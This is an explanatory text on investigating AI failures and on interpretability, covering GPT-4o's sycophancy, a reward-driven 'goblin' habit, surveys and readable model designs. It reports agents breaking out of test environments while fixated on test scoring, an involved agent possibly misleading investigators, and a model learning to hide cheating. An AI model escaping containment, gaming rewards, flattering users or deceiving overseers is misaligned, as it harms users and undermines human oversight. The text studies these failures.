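On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company noticed the problem within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

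OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release a new version of its model. The standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality among other things, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

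OpenAI's explanation of the cause also changed. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal (a score that training tries to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

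This is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and the account describes no experiment in which researchers retrained the model without one of the changes. The evidence is mainly what the developers had changed and what they knew about users' tastes, and it includes nothing about the model's activations.

The account also suggests why the user trial did not reveal the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval and then judged it partly by approval, because such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. A larger trial of the same kind would have had the same flaw, and its result would have seemed more certain.

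A probe for flattery might have caught the problem, but an ordinary test might have too. OpenAI's release checks included no such test, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Interpretability is most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought of, whereas flattery was already a named problem with its own research programme, and OpenAI's published guidelines prohibited it.

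### Where the goblins came from

A stranger habit took OpenAI much longer to explain. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, which did not seem alarming at the time. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated in several steps:

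1. Staff checked which conversations contained the word. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.
2. They compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
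3. They tracked the words through training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present.
4. They searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, so a habit rewarded in one setting could return through the data and spread to others.

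OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. The company resorted to a written instruction discouraging such mentions in Codex, its programming tool.

This diagnosis is better supported than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI directly measured which outputs the reward scored higher. It is less certain that the reward also caused the rise outside the Nerdy setting. The two rates rose together, but something else could have raised both, and OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests transfer. Retraining the same model without the reward would be a stronger test.

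Here, too, the investigators worked from outputs, rewards and training data. They could find the source without knowing how the model represents goblins, and knowing that alone wouldn't have been enough to identify which reward to remove. The habit was also easy to look for, because anyone can search millions of conversations for "goblin". A slight tendency to discourage users from seeing a doctor, for example, would appear in ordinary words and might never arouse suspicion. The number lists that passed on a preference for cats contained no searchable sign of it.

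### Agents' motives

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating software, had broken out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case in August. Cotra, a METR researcher, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents had been preoccupied with how the test was scored, and not just with obtaining the answers. The researchers could not fully confirm their analysis because they had relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the incident, to go through the records. They didn't believe that this agent had misled them, but they could not be sure.

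Even a correct account of what agents were trying to do would not explain why training had produced that aim. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, how such motives arise from the conditions of training and use. The goblin case suggests that such an investigation can be feasible when a company gives investigators access to its reward signals and training data.

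### Which cases get a report

NHTSA opened its Waymo investigation in October 2025 because of a single media report about a school bus in Atlanta. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no crashes and no reports from the manufacturer. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras that photograph passing vehicles, so illegally passing a school bus is much easier to document than passing too close to a cyclist. With language models, the developer usually decides whether to publish anything about a fault. It may be more willing to explain a funny fault than an embarrassing one, and may never notice a subtle one.

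Case reports also rarely include a denominator. The Straits Times reports that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, but not how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met there. The failure rate would be nearly one in ten if they met 200 buses, but about one in a thousand if they met 20,000. The counts also don't show whether people drive any better. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

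Even a thorough report can't show how much poor understanding of the system contributed to an accident. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or softened the impact. Volvo's braking system might have done the same, as might a rule that kept Herzberg's past positions or a labelling step that recognised her. All four were missing, and there is no natural way to divide the blame among them. A safety manager would reasonably start with the operator and the disabled braking system, because fixing them requires no knowledge of the system's internal representations. The remote worker's wrong answer in Austin and OpenAI's decision to override its testers could also be addressed without that knowledge.

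But investigators can only report causes that leave a record. The camera in Uber's car recorded every glance at the phone, but investigators could not tell from the log why the labels changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public reports of agent incidents mostly omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning, which could show things such as whether the agent misunderstood a request. Distraction and bad settings are therefore easier to find than faulty representations, and case reports may understate how often faulty representations contribute.

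## Surveys of firms, clinicians and researchers

Accident investigators depend on what a system recorded, but regulators can also ask companies how well they understand the AI they use, and researchers can ask doctors or AI specialists what they want and expect. These surveys are good evidence of what people believe and do, but they rarely test whether the beliefs are correct.

### British banks and insurers

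The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK financial firms, have run three surveys of how those firms use AI. The latest, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of respondents already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years.

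The regulators asked both groups how well they understood the AI technologies they had built or bought for their operations. Of the about 100 firms in the two groups, 34% claimed "complete understanding" and 46% only "partial understanding".

The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. In a third of all uses, another company had done most of the development or deployment, up from 17% in 2022. In human resources and in risk and compliance, the share was nearly two thirds. Vendors' secrecy, rather than the difficulty of understanding networks, therefore probably explains some of the 46%, but the survey doesn't separate the two.

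Firms that claimed complete understanding may have had fairly simple models in mind. The most common type was gradient boosting (32% of uses), which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Transformers made up 10%. Each firm also gave a single answer for all its systems, although the large international banks had a median of 49 uses each.

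The firms were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to overstate their understanding. The regulators published only anonymised totals, which may have encouraged honesty. But they give no response rate, and firms with a poor grasp of their AI may have been less willing to reply. According to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, another voluntary round was due to close on 31 July 2026, with results expected by the end of the year.

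### What explanation tools tell a bank

Among firms already using AI, 81% applied some method of explaining it. The most popular was feature importance (72%), which ranks the input variables, or features, by how much they affect the model's predictions. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, were second (64%).

Suppose a credit model gives a typical applicant a score of 50. When the bank enters one woman's income with a typical level of debt, the score is 70. With her debts and a typical income, it is 40, and with both her income and her debts, it is 65. Her income adds 20 points if the bank enters it first (50 to 70) and 25 if it enters her debts first (40 to 65), so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. By the same method, the value for her debts is −7.5. The two values add up to 15, the difference between her score and the typical one.

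The bank can now tell her that her debts lowered her score. If it had included her postcode, it could also have noticed that the postcode counted for more than it should. But the calculation uses only the model's outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same Shapley values, however differently they work inside, as with the two networks that drew the same skull.

Many firms apparently don't regard explanation methods as enough for complete understanding. About 72 firms used these methods and about 34 claimed complete understanding, so at least three dozen used them without claiming it.

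The firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in importance to their business and 16% as high. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. When the regulators asked what was holding back AI adoption, 79% of firms named transparency and explainability as a constraint, but only 16% called it a large one. A quarter said a lack of skilled staff was a large constraint. To monitor their models, 88% of the firms using AI relied on accuracy and similar measures of output.

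### Checking a claim to understand

People tend to overrate their understanding of things they use. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in detail how they work. On average, people lowered their ratings afterwards.

A regulator could test a bank in a similar way by giving its risk team fifty altered loan applications and asking the team to predict the model's decision on each before running the model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to make such predictions. A team with complete understanding should do far better than someone who knows only the average approval rate. The Bank of England's survey included no such test, so the 34% of firms that reported complete understanding may or may not understand their models better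 than the 46% that reported partial understanding.

The survey also can't show whether partial understanding leads to failures, because the results don't compare losses or incidents between the two groups. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Firms with partial understanding seem to rely more on models bought from vendors, and such a model could fail simply because the vendor developed it using data on another bank's customers.

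### What researchers expected of AI in 2028

AI researchers have doubted that users will soon be able to know why AI systems make particular choices. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The project asked respondents whether, for typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". This meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, even if the decision itself is wrong.

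| Chance that users will know the true reasons | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that a random part of the sample received this question and 912 people answered it. If they were a random sample of all the researchers invited, the estimate that 20% thought it more likely than not would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

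But most of those invited didn't take part. A reader's comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* puts the response rate at 15%. The optimists who replied would then be 3% of everyone invited (20% of 15%), so the true figure could range from 3%, if no non-respondents shared their view, to 88%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues found most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, although people in the same group can still disagree about AI. Another commenter thought the unusually generous payment would attract researchers whatever their opinions, but might attract more junior ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

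The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task, respondents put it 17 years away. When the researchers instead gave specific years and asked for the probability by each, the answers reached 50% at 34 years. Answers about human extinction varied less with wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace points out that the median was 5% for three versions of that question and 10% for the fourth.

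The "true reasons" question had only one version, and its wording was ambiguous. It concerns users and defines understanding as something the AI provides by explaining itself, so a researcher who expects specialists at AI companies to be able to interpret their networks by 2028 could still have answered "unlikely". Another question asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance, but the results cannot show how much of the extra optimism comes from the fifteen additional years and how much from asking about some systems instead of typical ones.

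Early evidence supports the pessimists. Most models that write out their reasoning came out after this survey, and Chen and colleagues found that this reasoning is often unfaithful. But they tested what the models wrote, tools for reading activations have improved since then, and 2028 is still more than a year away.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was carried out in December 2024 according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, 2,052 of them (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The expected date for machines that can outperform people at every task had moved from 2047 to 2042, and 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, up from 70% a year earlier.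 Neither the announcement nor Portfolio's article gives new figures for the "true reasons" question, so they don't show whether opinion on it has shifted.

The new sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Staff at these companies have the best access to the largest models and may know more than most researchers about how well current interpretability tools work on those models.

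### What doctors say and what they do

Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care and emergency clinicians in 2019 what they wanted from explanations of a model's predictions. The clinicians wanted to see which facts about the patient a prediction was based on, partly because they might have to justify their decisions to others.

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues compared doctors' opinions of explanations with their behaviour. They showed 86 intensive care doctors a series of patient cases on a computer and asked them to choose doses of two drugs. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which inputs had mattered most. The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who rated the explanations more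 useful were no more influenced by them.

The following year, the same group tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors in a hospital simulation suite as they reviewed AI recommendations, some of them deliberately unsafe. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but not noticeably longer at the explanations that might have helped them spot the problem. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much attention they paid to them. With 19 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

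Doctors may still have good reason to ask for explanations. An explanation may help a doctor talk with the patient's family, and a study of doses would not detect that benefit. But a hospital that chooses software because its doctors like the explanations can't assume that those doctors will catch more errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

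Specialists in AI safety seem to prefer research on testing and monitoring. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, each out of five, and multiplied the two scores. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25. Some areas had only four ratings, so their exact order means little, but the general preference for practical evaluation over theoretical work was strong. The ratings reflect where specialists think research effort would be most productive, and a specialist with this preference could still want to understand networks much better.

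### Horvitz and West's warning

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works, and that time to understand it is running out. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they are concerned partly because AI systems now design and refine other AI systems and can model human fear, uncertainty and the need for belonging.

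Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, also wrote that neural networks' capabilities were emerging faster than the understanding of their underlying principles, but he called the period exciting and emphasised the new research it had inspired.

Other prominent people in the field agree that understanding is poor. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes him and adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions. The page also reports, however, that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed the black-box problem had been solved. Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, repeated this to the US Senate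 but later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

These informed opinions make it hard to argue that only outsiders find networks opaque. It is harder to establish whether the gap between capability and understanding is widening, as Horvitz and West believe, because that requires comparable measurements of both over time. Capability has hundreds of benchmarks, but there are few comparisons of understanding on a fixed network. One is Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL, where a looser standard may account for part of the apparent progress. GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, and companies have since released many generations of much larger models.

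## Tests of architectures built to be readable

Developers can design a model to be readable from the start instead of trying to interpret a finished network. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do this whenever a decision has serious consequences.

Rudin objects to explanations added to a network after it is built. If such an explanation agrees with the network in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge or doctor reading it can't tell whether her case is one of them. If it agreed in every case, it could replace the network. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, as D'Amour's image classifiers did, and she expects a large enough set of such models to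 include some that a person can follow. She thinks nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model does equally well.

### Tables, pictures and text

The evidence for Rudin's view is best for tabular data, where every input is a named quantity such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

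- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

A defence lawyer can check this list in a minute and object that it treats young men and young women differently. But both models were right only about two thirds of the time, so the data may have contained little extra information that a more complex model could use.

Caruana and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, they predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their readable model added together a separate curve for each variable and terms for a few pairs of variables. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read.

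A simple formula can still be a bad model, as Epic's first sepsis model was.

Photographs are a harder case for Rudin because a single pixel means nothing, so nobody can write three short rules about pixels that recognise a boat. The pixels must first be turned into meaningful quantities, and people use neural networks because they do this well. Rudin and her colleagues built an image classifier that explains its answers by showing similar patches from training pictures, for example by matching one bird's head to another's. It was about as accurate as ordinary networks, but it measures similarity using its own internal representations. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise or image compression that people hardly notice could change which patches it treated as similar, so the explanation "this looks like that" was less readable than it seemed.

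### Named concepts between the input and the output

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first maps an input x to scores for a list of named concepts, c = φ(x). The second computes the answer from those scores alone, y = ψ(c). In the simplest version, the second stage multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

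Suppose an engineer rebuilds the boat network this way, with three concepts. A user uploads a picture of a boat on a trailer, partly covered by a tarpaulin, and the first stage scores the hull at only 0.3.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after the user sets the hull to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Mast | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wheels | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
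| Constant | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | −1.0 | 1.8 |

The logistic function converts the total into a probability. A total of −1.0 gives a 27% chance of a boat, and 1.8 gives 86%, so the user's correction reverses the answer. Without testing any such images, the engineer can also see from the negative weight on wheels that the model will tend to do badly with boats on trailers.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern version of this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their models did no worse than an ordinary network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays. When they used 112 traits, such as wing colour, to tell apart 200 species of bird, they were about 76% to 80% accurate, depending on the training method, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. People also had to label the traits, which is expensive and limits the model to concepts someone has thought of.

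The first stage is still a neural network that nobody fully understands. It could be detecting water instead of hulls, in which case the table above would show a high hull score for any picture of the sea. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that the pixels affecting the concept scores in such models often didn't match the part of the image where the concept was.

### Scores that carry more than their names

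A concept score can also contain information about something other than the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose the first stage gives a hull 0.95 when the boat is afloat and 0.75 when it is ashore. A reader would take both scores as a clear yes, but with a weight of 4 the difference changes the total by 0.8, so the model is using water as a cue although "water" isn't on the list. If the user corrects the hull score to 1, she also unknowingly marks the boat as afloat for the second stage.

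Training encourages the concept scores to carry extra information whenever both stages learn together, because any information that improves the final answer lowers the error. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), the only two concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. The scores still helped distinguish odd from even digits in images of other digits.

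Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every score to yes or no, or by training the second stage on the true labels instead of the first stage's scores. In the bird experiment, the models with separately trained stages had 76% accuracy, and the jointly trained model had 80%. Some of that four-point difference may have come from leakage, in which case the labels on the jointly trained model's scores described them less accurately.

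### Removing nearly all the connections

Researchers can also make a network more readable without choosing its concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each layer's tables of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

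To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. At the same level of general ability, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense one. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the model did depend on it.

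The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another detects which kind of mark opened it, and an attention head (part of an attention layer) copies that information to the place where the string must close.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

A second circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, while a list inside another list needs two at the end. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

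1. The network marks every opening bracket in the code so far.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the preceding tokens and uses the average as a measure of how deeply nested the list is.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. Above it, the model closes two brackets.

The second step is prone to error because an average depends on the length of the code as well as the number of brackets. In a made-up example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07.

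| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose internals nobody had analyzed. This is a good result because a mechanism found in a readable model led researchers to a fault in ordinary ones. It doesn't prove that the dense models also take an average, since long lists could cause their errors for another reason. An ordinary test that varied the length of the lists would also have revealed the fault, as with the taxi network's trouble with long trips, but the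 circuit helped the researchers choose which tests to try.

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even so, their short account of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task, which is a serious limitation for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They also acknowledge that switching off the rest of the network, as they did, is an imperfect check. The XOR experiments showed that several incompatible explanations can pass even strict checks.

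### A hundred to a thousand times the computing power

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software would reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, because of basic constraints on how computers handle scattered zeros, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

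Keeping more non-zero weights makes a model of a given size more capable but harder to interpret. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both capability and interpretability. But the researchers had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and longer training generally made the circuits bigger. More complex tasks also produced circuits whose parts still served several functions.

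The remaining option is to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with small translators between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task worked less well. Gao and colleagues would like to try this on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, where even a partial explanation might be useful.

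### What a single weight is for

Other researchers used the published sparse models to test a stronger claim. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters in any text, not just in one task.

The researchers set a weight to zero and collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for recognising such passages. For example, one weight in a model trained on children's stories affected predictions around words like "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. If the rule was right, the first step should undo most of the effect of zeroing the weight, and the second very little. They excluded any rule that covered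 more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights with a good rule, on the text used to write it | On one new sample of text | Reliably, over ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

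The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of reliably described weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The table also shows that a weak test can easily make a network look more interpretable than it is. Almost none of the rules for Pythia's weights held up on new text, though the first column alone suggests that one weight in eight was interpretable.

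The paper's summary gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is more favorable than the last column. The large majority of non-zero weights still have no reliable rule, including about three quarters of the weights that affect predictions most. Some of the other weights without a reliable rule have effects too small for the test to measure well, so a failed rule doesn't prove that a weight has no clear role.

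Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that the zero weights are trivially easy to understand, since they do nothing. But a figure for how much of the network is understood would be nearly meaningless if it included them. About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, so someone could claim to have explained over 99% of the network even if only 15% of the other weights have a reliable rule.

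### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a start-up, says it has built a readable language model at a much larger scale and for a much lower price. It released the eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 and described it fully in June. This account of the model's performance relies entirely on the company.

The model is mostly an ordinary transformer. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the transformer's final activations, h, into three parts:

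h = known concepts + unknown concepts + correction

The known concepts are 33,732 named topics and styles, such as "Risk and Danger". An AI system used these names to label passages in more than a trillion tokens of training text, and the model learned a direction for each name. The unknown concepts are 101,196 further, unnamed directions that the model formed by itself. The correction is what remains after subtracting the first two parts. Because the output layer is linear, the company can state exactly how much each part added to the score of any word.

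This split is exact for any h because the correction is defined to make the sum equal h. When someone uses the model without steering it, the output layer receives the same activations it would without the split. The concepts get their influence during training, when Guide Labs randomly removes some of the correction so that the model learns to work without it.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design with no correction, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. It called interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. But when Guide Labs later removed the correction from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four, reached only about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model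 lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The two experiments differed in several ways and may not conflict, but the company decided to keep the correction.

### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions, but this figure combines known and unknown concepts. Suppose a word's score consists of 1 point from known concepts, 6 from unknown ones and 1 from the correction. Concepts then account for 7 of the 8 points, or 87.5%. The share would be the same if known concepts contributed 6 points and unknown ones 1, but a reader could then follow three quarters of the prediction instead of an eighth. To judge how readable the model is, a customer would need the share for known concepts alone.

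An analyst can guess a name for each unknown concept from the words it promotes, which puts her in much the same position as someone interpreting a sparse autoencoder.

Even if every concept behind a prediction had a name, much would remain unexplained. Guide Labs gives the example of a user who asks whether to put all her savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to one part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the passage's topic, and dangerous advice to buy the stock might well involve the same concepts. The list also wouldn't show how the 32 layers below the concept module produced one recommendation rather than the other. The company says it doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

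### What the model gives up

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used between two and 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% across seven tests, and the other models' averages range from 48.2% to 67.3%. It beats the two weakest, LLaMA 2 and an early DeepSeek model, only because of one test of school mathematics, a subject Guide Labs emphasised late in training. Without that test, its average would be about 53%, slightly below their 54% and 55%. All six competitors are at least a year and a half old.

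The effect of readability on performance is clearer from a comparison of models with and without the concept module. Guide Labs trained both kinds at several small sizes and found that the module only slightly changed the relationship between computing power and performance. The largest of these models used about a 250th of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B, so the claim that the same holds for large models is an extrapolation. It may be right, since the module makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. But the effect is probably small largely because the module constrains the rest of the network so little.

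Guide Labs also reports that models became more interpretable as they grew. But in the final third of the full training run, the known and unknown concepts began to overlap, and the company needed another round of training to separate them. After the main run, strengthening a named concept to control the model gave worse results overall than asking for the topic in the prompt, because it made the writing worse. Roughly a third of concepts, from among the less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers tried to activate them. Further training designed to improve control through concepts brought the method about level with the earlier result for prompting.

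### Training can spoil the labels

Training a model to look readable may make its labels less reliable than they appear. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model under pressure to write acceptable reasoning learned to hide its cheating. Concept labels could also mislead without the model learning to hide anything, through leakage. Guide Labs itself mentions a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If an employer used such a model to rank job applicants, the readout would correctly show that "sports" had raised one applicant's score, but an auditor would see no sign that gender may have affected it.

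In the main training run, Guide Labs protected against leakage by often replacing the model's concept scores with the true labels, so that the output layer couldn't rely on anything extra in the scores. In a small test, the company gradually removed this protection completely. The model's abilities didn't suffer. But when another AI system rated how well the concepts' names matched the words they promoted, the rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 with partial protection. So a model's labels can become less meaningful without ordinary performance tests revealing it.

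Guide Labs phased out the protection in the last stage of training Steerling-8B, because true labels aren't available when people use the model. The rating for names stayed at about 3.8, which is reassuring, but the rating had become weaker evidence. In the same stage, the company also rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words whenever researchers strengthened that concept, which is almost what the rating measures. A score for overlap between known and unknown concepts can't show whether a concept carries only what its name says, since "sports" could carry information about gender without overlapping with any unknown concept.

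To check some of the system's names for concepts, Guide Labs showed a small group of annotators lists of words associated with each concept and asked how well different names fitted. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. This suggests that the names describe the training text well, but it provides little evidence about whether the concepts inside the model also represent anything else.

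No outside group appears to have tested Steerling-8B's labels. A test could plant hidden behaviours in the model, as in AuditBench, and compare auditors who can see its concepts with auditors who can only chat with it. A harder version would plant a bias that acts through a harmless-looking concept.

### Easier to inspect, but safer?

The best-known case in which readability may have prevented harm involves pneumonia patients. In the 1990s, a rule-based model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Their risk was lower only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home could have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate than the simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because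 it might have learned the same pattern and others they couldn't see. Two decades later, an additive model built by Caruana and colleagues also learned the asthma pattern, but as a separate term that doctors could recognise and remove. This is good evidence that developers can catch faults by reading a model, though it doesn't show how patients fared.

Concept bottleneck models made fewer errors than an ordinary network in one test of reliability under a distribution shift. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared mostly in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The ordinary network got about 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Traits such as a yellow wing occur in many species, so they appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a less useful shortcut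 for recognising them. The improvement did not depend on anyone reading the concepts.

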